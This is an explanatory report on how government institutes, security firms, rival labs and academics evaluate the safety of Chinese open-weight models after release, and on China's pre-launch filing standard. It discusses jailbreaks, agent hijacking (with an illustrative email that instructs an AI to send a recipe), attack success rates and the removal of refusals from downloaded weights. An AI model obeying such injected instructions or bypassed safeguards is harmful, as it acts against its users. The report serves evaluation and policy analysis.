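# Independent safety evaluations of Chinese open-weight AI models after release

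## Who tests Chinese open-weight models, and what do their scores measure?

Chinese open-weight models are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters. The best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese companies that release capable open-weight models. Since early 2025, government institutes, security firms, rival laboratories and academics have tested such models for safety after release, using questions they choose themselves. They check whether a model answers dangerous requests, how easily a determined user can get around its refusals, and whether an attacker can make it act against its user. Separately, China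 requires developers to complete a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public.

### What publishing the weights makes possible

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which then hold everything the model has learned. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Anzen Research, a small auditing group. A company that keeps its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their flagship models, lets customers send requests to its servers and read the replies. It can log or block requests, close an account, or change the model overnight.

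Once a model's weights are on a public site such as Hugging Face, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without the developer's permission or an account that the developer could close. The copy also stays the same over time, so a second team can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Anyone who can run the model can also change it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that users can alter the safety mechanisms of DeepSeek's models along with everything else.

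In the test reports, a refusal is when a model declines a request, as when a homework helper trained to give only hints won't give a pupil the finished answer. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. For instance, the pupil might then say that he is the teacher and needs an answer key, and the model gives it to him.

Agent hijacking requires a model that works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. Suppose a teacher asks the homework helper to summarise the day's emails. One email contains a line telling any AI that reads it to send back a pancake recipe, and the helper sends the recipe. The teacher may never notice. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, traces the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally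 combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

A homework helper on a school's website may give only hints because it was trained to. This habit is a model-level safeguard, since it is part of the model's weights. The website might also run a second program that compares each reply with the answer sheet and blocks a match, which is a system-level safeguard. A pupil who downloads the model and runs it at home keeps the trained habit but loses the filter. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has both types of protection. Baptista and Chen, reporting on its launch in August 2026, list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. The critics they cite say that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

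### The testers

The centre that wrote the hijacking paper, which appears most often below, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its web page now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", the subject of *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). The centre published its evaluations of Chinese models up to September 2026 under the name CAISI.

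CAISI has the hardware to run the largest models and a stock of private test questions that developers cannot train on, though outsiders cannot check those questions either. The centre also has a stake in the results. Its listed tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems, including searching for backdoors and foreign influence, and working towards American dominance of international standards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the centre's first large study of a Chinese developer in September 2025, quoted Lutnick on how far DeepSeek trailed American AI. That stake is a reason to read CAISI's methods closely, and the centre publishes them in some detail.

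Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works mainly on the most advanced models of any origin. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 and includes open ones where relevant. In July 2026 it published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

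Security firms are usually the fastest to test new models. Cisco published jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after its release. In June 2026, Graphistry and Semgrep had separate results on GLM-5.2 within about nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That autumn, the firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on simulated cyberattacks and on following instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These firms know how attackers work, but many also sell protection against the dangers they report.

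Rival laboratories have an even clearer interest in the outcome. They also have full control over a comparable closed model and can run it with its safeguards on or off, which few other testers can do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They date CAISI's assessment of the same model to 17 September 2026.

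Academics run their own tests and build many of the tools that other evaluators use. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used as the basis for its early hijacking experiments. A Carnegie Mellon team built ExploitBench, a set of 41 real browser vulnerabilities for measuring whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. A university group or small auditor may lack the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, whose weights alone fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. It can instead rent access from a hosting company, but the company's own filters can then affect the results. Anzen Research warns that some of the refusal figures in its Kimi K3 audit measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

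The weights these testers download do not come with the training data, the developer's internal test results or any record of how people use the model.

| Published | Tester | Model | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Cisco | DeepSeek R1 | Jailbreaks |
| 30 September 2025 | NIST's CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives |
| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship |
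| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability |
| June 2026 | Graphistry and Semgrep, separately | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models | Cyber capability |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber capability and safeguards |
| After 27 July 2026 | Anzen Research | Kimi K3 | Misaligned behaviour, persuasion, refusals |
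| 17 September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability |
| 29 September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability and safeguards |
| October 2026 | Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Simulated cyberattacks, following instructions |
| 30 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | Attack-code development |

From June 2026, almost all the testing is about hacking, and biology appears only once. Qwen has no row of its own. It appears only in the censorship part of CAISI's Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, which included one Qwen model as a comparison.

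### How CAISI sets up a test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes CAISI's method most fully. It is dated 8 July and, according to NIST (2026), came out on 17 July. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. To check that neither the compression nor a configuration mistake had impaired the model's performance, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

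CAISI's scores apply to the model that a person gets by downloading it. CAISI did not test the model through Z.ai's own service or any other company's, and it warns that such services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The chatbot on Z.ai's website, for example, may have filters that CAISI did not test.

CAISI tests American models through their developers' services because the weights are private, and the version it uses depends on what it is measuring. For capability tests, it uses versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, since refusals would hide what the model can do. For tests of safeguards or resistance to hijacking, it uses the public version with any filters the developer has set up. It adds no filters to the Chinese models in either case, to match what a user would have on a private server. The safeguard scores therefore compare Chinese models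 without added filters to American models with any filters their developers provide, so they cannot show on their own how much of a gap lies in the models themselves. The capability scores also need care, because the public cannot use the unfiltered American versions that produced them.

CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place. People who have the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

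The joint test of Kimi K3 did not follow this routine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the planned release of the weights, so the two institutes could not download the model. They said the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and they labelled the results preliminary.

Scores depend on the choice of questions as well as the hardware. CAISI (2026) noted that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which included unpublished tests and was fixed before CAISI saw any results, the model resembled one released eight months earlier. Scores from different editions of a test may not be comparable. CAISI added political questions between its DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking evaluations, and it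 warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

### The arithmetic of a compliance rate

Most safeguard results come down to one fraction. If a tester sends a model n harmful requests and the model answers c of them as asked, the compliance rate is

p = c / n

and its standard error, the typical distance between this measured rate and the rate that an endless supply of similar requests would give, is

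SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

CAISI's cyber safeguard test has 30 requests. If a model complies with three of them, its measured compliance rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range, two standard errors either side, would extend below zero, so that approximation is unreliable here. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives a range of about 3% to 26% for the true rate.

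Scores based on 30 requests are imprecise. Suppose one model complies with three of the 30 and a second complies with six. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so chance could easily have produced it. Comparing the models request by request can be somewhat more precise, since both face the same requests. Reducing the standard error on a 10% rate to one point would take 900 requests. The standard error formula gives zero for a model that complies with none of the requests, but a model that complies with one request in ten would still comply with none of the 30 about 4% of the time. Thirty requests per model are enough to detect large gaps, since the difference between 10% and 90% is about ten times its standard error.

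These calculations treat the 30 requests as independent draws from a larger pool of malicious requests. CAISI wrote its requests to cover particular activities, such as sabotage and evading common defences. A model may respond similarly to several requests about the same activity, in which case the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. NIST AI 800-3, which offers guidance on this problem, urges evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results.

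An attack success rate is the same kind of fraction, with attacks in place of plain requests, and here the number of attempts can change the answer completely. If an attack works with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of working at least once in 30 independent tries (1 − 0.95^30). Two testers could therefore correctly publish 5% and 79% for the same model if one reports the average success rate per attempt and the other reports whether any attempt worked. Irregular's cyberattack results are of the second type, since AsiaOne gives the number of scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed "at least once".

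Real attempts are not fully independent, however. In CAISI's hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, attacks across five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each task. If each attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, independent of the others, the formula would have given nearly 100%. The shortfall suggests that the tasks differed greatly, with some attacks sure to work eventually and others hardly ever working. The formula is therefore best treated as an upper limit when only an average rate is known.

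Someone who runs a model at home can easily keep trying, because no provider can notice a hundred failed attempts and close the account. The at-least-once figure is therefore more relevant to deliberate misuse of open weights. The average is a better guide to how often a single malicious email would cause trouble for an ordinary user of an agent.

The hijacking rate also depends on the attacker's skill. In the same experiments, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, while attacks that CAISI and UK AISI developed specifically for that model succeeded in 81%. A low success rate for ready-made attacks alone is therefore weak evidence of safety. CAISI now reports results for both ready-made attacks from public sources and attacks that an automated system tailors to each model.

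In its test of cyber requests, CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports the most effective one. This is sensible because a real attacker would also use whatever works best, but the highest of 30 noisy scores is partly due to luck. If every jailbreak truly worked on 10% of requests, and their results were independent, the best one would still score about 22% on a test of 30 requests. CAISI avoids this problem in its hijacking test by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and scoring it on another. It describes no such split for the jailbreaks, so small increases under "best jailbreak" deserve some caution.

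### What the graders count

CAISI uses other language models to classify whether each reply is "fully compliant" with the request. It also scores the content of each reply against a rubric of relevant keywords for that question. The score is the percentage of those keywords that appear in the reply.

A request for a bread recipe shows why it is useful to measure both compliance and detail. The rubric might have ten items, including flour, salt, proofing time and oven temperature. A normal recipe with nine of them is compliant and scores 90% for detail. A second reply, after a jailbreak, agrees to help but mostly talks about the joy of baking and includes only two of the items. A grader might well mark it compliant, although it has too little information to bake from. A third reply declines to give a recipe but mentions three of the items while explaining why. It counts as a refusal, even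 though it contains more of the items than the second. CAISI added the measure of detail to identify replies like the second, because a jailbreak can produce an answer with no useful information.

Graders also make mistakes, which can inflate scores when compliance is rare. If a grader catches 95% of compliant replies and wrongly marks 5% of refusals as compliant, a model with a true compliance rate of 10% would score 14%, because the wrongly marked refusals would outnumber the missed compliant replies. With the same grader, a model with a true rate of 90% would score 86%. Such errors pull scores towards the middle and make models look more alike than they are.

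Agentic tasks need different measures. In its hijacking test, CAISI records partial as well as full completion of the attacker's task, so a model that obeys the attacker but fails to finish the task is not automatically counted as secure. For work on software exploits, CAISI gives a model ten ExploitBench tasks and counts how many messages it completes, up to a maximum of 300, before it or its filters refuse to continue. These tasks have no overtly malicious framing, whereas CAISI gave the 30 cyber requests a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose because so many requests in this field are dual-use, meaning that a defender might make them as readily as a criminal. A model can do well on the cyber requests and badly on the exploit tasks, since refusing an openly criminal request takes much less judgement than working out the purpose of a technical one.

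A model can comply with a request and give a detailed answer that is still wrong. For example, a bread recipe with all ten keywords would get full marks for detail even if it gave an oven temperature of 900 degrees. CAISI says its biology questions assess compliance and detail but not accuracy.

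## What must a Chinese developer test before a public launch?

Before a Chinese company offers a chatbot to the general public in mainland China, it must assess the chatbot's safety and file with the authorities. The assessment covers 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination and other people's rights. The company can write the test questions itself, and its model passes the main test if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks.

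The legal duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Two technical documents, not the measures, set the question counts and pass marks. The earlier one is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003 and issued by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The current one is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both into English.

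### Who has to file

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They also cover providing these services through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

The duty to assess and file in Article 17 is narrower. It covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Interim Measures do not define. A general chatbot that millions of people can ask about the news seems an obvious case, while a tool that only removes background noise from recordings would be much harder to include.

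Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A company that opens a homework helper to every pupil in Shanghai is a provider and may have to file, but a university that builds the same helper for an experiment and never opens it to the public is exempt. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other agencies take "technical measures", which would presumably include blocking it.

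### From the test to the filing

TC260-003 describes the paperwork in more detail than its successor does. The developer first prepares lists of test questions and sensitive keywords, then assesses its training data, model and safety measures. It can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. For each provision, the developer records whether the service conforms, does not conform or is not covered by it, and attaches evidence or reasons.

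If the company did the safety assessment itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part. One person may sign in two roles. The company submits the report when it files. Article 17 also requires it to file its algorithm under separate rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules came into force in 2022, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

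TC260-003 identifies the authority that receives the filing only as the "main oversight department". The Interim Measures require a provider to cooperate with official inspections, explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and provide technical help. An outside inspector could also use the assessment methods in GB/T 45654, which include reading logs, interviewing the staff who monitor the service and typing test questions into it. However, none of the three documents requires the regulator to repeat the developer's tests or anyone to publish the results. Outsiders can read CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, but they have no equivalent right to see the scores in a Chinese filing.

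Failing a provision does not automatically end the process. Under TC260-003, the developer explains the failure and proves that another measure has the same effect or describes how it will comply later. The report's conclusion is then that the company has "partially met" the requirements. TC260-003 has no rule on whether the regulator should accept such a report. Under GB/T 45654, each item is marked compliant or non-compliant, and there is no overall verdict. The regulator therefore seems to have a good deal of discretion.

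Penalties under the Interim Measures include warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem. If a company refuses to correct it, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. The Interim Measures also refer to penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. A recent revision of that law added a clause on AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. After an important model update, GB/T 45654 requires the company to reassess the service in-house.

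### How binding the standard is

GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025. A standards seller's entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as a recommended national standard, so it lacks the legal force of the Interim Measures. But the standard's introduction includes filing among its uses, and its scope includes serving as a reference for the authorities, so a developer that ignored it would be taking a risk. CSET's translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

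The standard's numbers also differ in status. The 90% pass mark and a 5% limit on bad material in a data source are in the main text. The question bank sizes, refusal rates and keyword rules are in an appendix marked "for reference". The older TC260-003 has nearly all the same figures. GB/T 45654 has no clause withdrawing it, so the status of TC260-003's extra provisions is unclear.

### The 31 risks and the question banks

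The risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or violence, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
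- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

A developer prepares three banks of test questions. The largest checks whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. Another contains questions that the model should refuse, and a third contains questions that it should answer. GB/T 45654 sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

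| What the developer tests | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
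| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |

The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a developer with the smallest permitted bank, 2,000 questions, can choose the subjects of the other 870. The bank of questions the model should refuse has to cover only the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Developers should update both banks at least once a month.

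The 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing. The main test is therefore a test of model-level safeguards.

The third bank contains questions that a model should answer, which prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. These questions cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A general chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would therefore risk failing. Outside testers have separately measured whether chatbots' answers are accurate or balanced.

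The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The list must include 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each type of discrimination. These add up to 2,500, so the developer decides what most of the list covers. Keywords help filter training data and check the model's answers. They can also serve as a system-level safeguard by screening what users type.

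The developer takes a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks, the developer must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters all the data before training. The filtered data must meet the 96% and 98% marks in the table. Other rules cover copyright, consent for personal information and the mix of Chinese and foreign sources.

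### What a pass establishes

A hypothetical developer tests a text-only chatbot in Chinese with the smallest permitted question banks. Human reviewers check 1,000 answers and find that 930 contain none of the 31 risks. Software checks another 1,000 and accepts 940. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and only nine of the 300 it should answer (3%). With these results, the model passes every test of its answers.

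These samples are large enough that the human reviewers' 93% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, by the formula in the previous section. A test of 30 requests, like CAISI's cyber safeguard test, would have a standard error almost six times as large at the same rate. The Chinese score therefore measures fairly precisely how the model handles questions like those in the bank.

The refusal test is much less informative about any single danger. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions to refuse are about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, it would score 96%, as in the example. A model with no safeguards on terrorism could therefore get the same score as one that makes occasional mistakes on every subject. The main test has the same weakness. A model could fail every question on three of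 the political risks, or about 75 of the 1,000, and still score above 92%. Reviewers who read the failures would probably notice such a pattern, but the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk.

Luck matters more when a model is close to the pass mark. A model that refuses 94% of such questions in the long run falls short of the required 95%, but it has about a 28% chance of passing a 300-question test. If its developer tried three times with independent samples, the chance of passing at least once would be above 60%. Neither technical document limits the number of attempts.

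The developer may also have trained the model on similar questions, or even the same ones. One acceptable way to improve safety under GB/T 45654 is to build a bank of risky test questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. The standard does not require a separate bank for the final assessment. The monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

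### Weapons, hacking, adversarial prompts, agents and languages

GB/T 45654 does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A developer could include a question about making a poison under the categories of promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health or "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to. These categories also fit poorly, because a technical answer can help a poisoner without promoting anything.

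GB/T 45654 oddly omits a short passage on dangerous capabilities that appeared in the 2024 document, TC260-003. The passage told providers to pay attention to the risk that people might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It also urged caution towards AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. TC260-003 set no test questions or pass marks for any of these dangers.

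GB/T 45654 does not mention malware or requests for help with cyberattacks. Its cybersecurity rules mostly protect the provider and its service. For example, the provider must audit its code for vulnerabilities, check the model for backdoors and keep its training systems separate from those that serve users. A service could meet these requirements and still write attack code when users ask for it.

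*Adversarial prompts.* Providers must monitor user input for malicious content, including injection and "adversarial attacks". The assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents, detection plans and logs. The standard doesn't require jailbreak tests or set a maximum attack success rate. It defines a bank of risky questions as one "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", so a thorough developer might well include jailbreaks, though a bank could contain only plain questions.

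The standard does not mention agents, and its test questions cover generated text, images, audio and video. No test examines how a model behaves when given access to a mailbox or browser. The rule on monitoring for injection attacks might extend to instructions hidden in an email, as in the pancake example, but no test checks whether a model would follow them. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control must have protection suited to their risk, but the standard leaves the choice of protection to the provider.

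The question banks must cover every language that the service supports, which TC260-003 did not require. No language has a minimum number of questions or a separate pass mark. If 100 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank are in English, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them. A model that failed every English question and passed every Chinese one would then score about 95%. A foreign user who downloads this model and uses it in English would get little of the safety that the score suggests.

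### Whether publishing weights triggers the duty

None of the three documents has a rule on publishing model weights. Under the most natural reading of the Interim Measures, uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face does not by itself require a filing. The rules apply to services that generate content for the mainland public, and weights generate no content until someone runs them. Article 2 also exempts companies that develop models without offering such a service.

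This reading is not certain. The definition of a provider includes those who offer generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means", and a regulator could try to stretch those words to cover a public download. Even without this argument, the government could stop a release by legal or other means, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. He infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

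A developer may publish a model's weights and also run a chatbot on it. If the chatbot is open to the mainland public and falls under Article 17, the developer files for it, and the weights benefit from whatever safety training the developer did to pass. But the filing is for the service, and nothing in the standard requires the published weights to be the version the developer assessed.

A company that downloads a model and uses it to run a public service in mainland China becomes a provider itself. If the service is based on someone else's foundation model, TC260-003 also requires that model to have been through filing. This gives developers a commercial reason to file, since Chinese businesses could not otherwise build public services on their models. The newer standard, GB/T 45654, omits this requirement and only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use. The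 Interim Measures require foundation models to have "lawful sources".

GB/T 45654 has new rules for services that run on a user's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, install a security module that reviews the output, and send updates when the device is online. These rules are designed for a provider that stays in contact with the device. Someone in Germany who downloads only the weights does not get the security module, and the filing rules do not apply to a private copy there.

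*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of policies in China, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

### What changed in 2026

China's government has supported open-weight development, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warned that this support might not last. By July 2026, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign users' access to their strongest models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), the think tank that published *Red Lines*. One option was to bar public release altogether. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and openness in AI. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi also called for security, controllability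 and better protection against loss of control.

Analysts disagreed about where this would lead. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw China moving towards three tiers, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Webster, writing four days later, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He doubted that fear of dissidents using open models would cause a crackdown, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely. He thought a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to prompt one.

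TC260 released the main official guidance, version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, on 14 September 2026, guided by the Cyberspace Administration, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names several of the dangers missing from GB/T 45654. It warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that self-improving systems might develop beyond human prediction and control. The framework has separate appendices on grading risks and on managing the risks of agents.

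The framework also lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to the interviewer in a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The guest, law professor Wen Yuheng, said the framework is guidance and not mandatory law, though regulators can use it as a standard when supervising companies. It therefore adds no compulsory weapons or hacking test to the filing.

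The binding changes were narrower. New rules on AI companions require a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to a University of Cologne blog. By late October, new export controls on AI had followed, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight". DeepSeek has since set its own safety conditions for publishing weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

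## What do Chinese developers test and publish beyond the filing?

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for the models they release. The scores in their filings stay private, so anyone who downloads a model's weights must rely on outside tests and what the developer discloses voluntarily. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have each gone beyond the legal minimum at least once, in very different ways.

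### How often developers publish results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The firm could match published safety results to 31 of these models (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story. Only nine (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch.

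For 813 releases, the researchers found no safety disclosure. That leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result they could match to the model. A general statement that a company tests its models for safety would presumably fall into this group.

Insisting on safety results for the specific model is reasonable, because closely related models can behave very differently. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, yet it reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on a test of writing software exploits. A safety result for GLM-5.2 would therefore be a poor guide to GLM-5.3. Timing also matters more for open weights than for a hosted chatbot, because the company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

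The count's main limit is that companies may have tested some of the 813 releases without publishing the results. Some almost certainly did, since a company must assess a public chatbot before launching it in mainland China. The total also covers almost six years and gives a minor model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, so it could hide recent improvement. Without the same count for American companies, it can't show how unusual the Chinese companies are.

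The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades the safety practices of AI companies in different countries. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, put Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in the same tier as two American companies, xAI and Meta, well behind the top three. Companies in this tier had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessments. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from Europe received failing grades. Weak disclosure is not unique to China, although these grades depend on reviewers' judgement and cover governance as well as tests.

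### DeepSeek's safety evaluation in *Nature*

DeepSeek's most detailed safety evaluation accompanied its paper on the reasoning model R1. The paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after the company released the model's weights.

DeepSeek tested R1 on six public benchmarks. Several, including HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and SimpleSafetyTests, consist mainly of harmful requests that a model should decline. BBQ measures social bias in answers to ambiguous questions. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. DeepSeek compared R1 with its own V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1.

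DeepSeek scored R1 both with and without the filter it runs around the model, which is the most useful part of the design because people who download R1 don't get the filter. The filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to a second language model, which judges whether the conversation is unsafe.

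DeepSeek concluded that R1 without the filter had a moderate level of safety, similar to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the filter, R1 compared well with the other leading models. The filter made the largest difference on HarmBench. DeepSeek also tried jailbreaks, which greatly increased R1's share of unsafe answers when the filter was off. It advised anyone building a service on the model to add similar protection, and warned that further training could weaken the safeguards in public weights.

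DeepSeek chose the benchmarks behind these results, and any of the models might have seen some of the questions in training because they are public. But DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate how badly its model performs without a filter, so the comparison is fairly strong evidence that much of the safety of its service came from the filter and was not part of the released weights.

DeepSeek did not make such reports routine. The system card (the document describing a model and its testing) for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention safety tests before launch, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The newsletter acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them.

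### What Alibaba has published for Qwen

Alibaba's 2024 technical report on Qwen2 included a small safety test. The company gave harmful requests in several languages to its largest Qwen2 model, to GPT-4 and to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The requests concerned illegal activities, fraud, pornography and privacy, which overlap with the 31 risks in the Chinese standard. The test did not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks as separate subjects. The Qwen2 model gave harmful answers about as often as GPT-4 and much less often than Mixtral.

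The May 2025 report on Qwen3 gives many scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and languages but has no comparable safety test. Later that year, Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a separate family of small safety models that label a user's request or another model's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. They support 119 languages and dialects.

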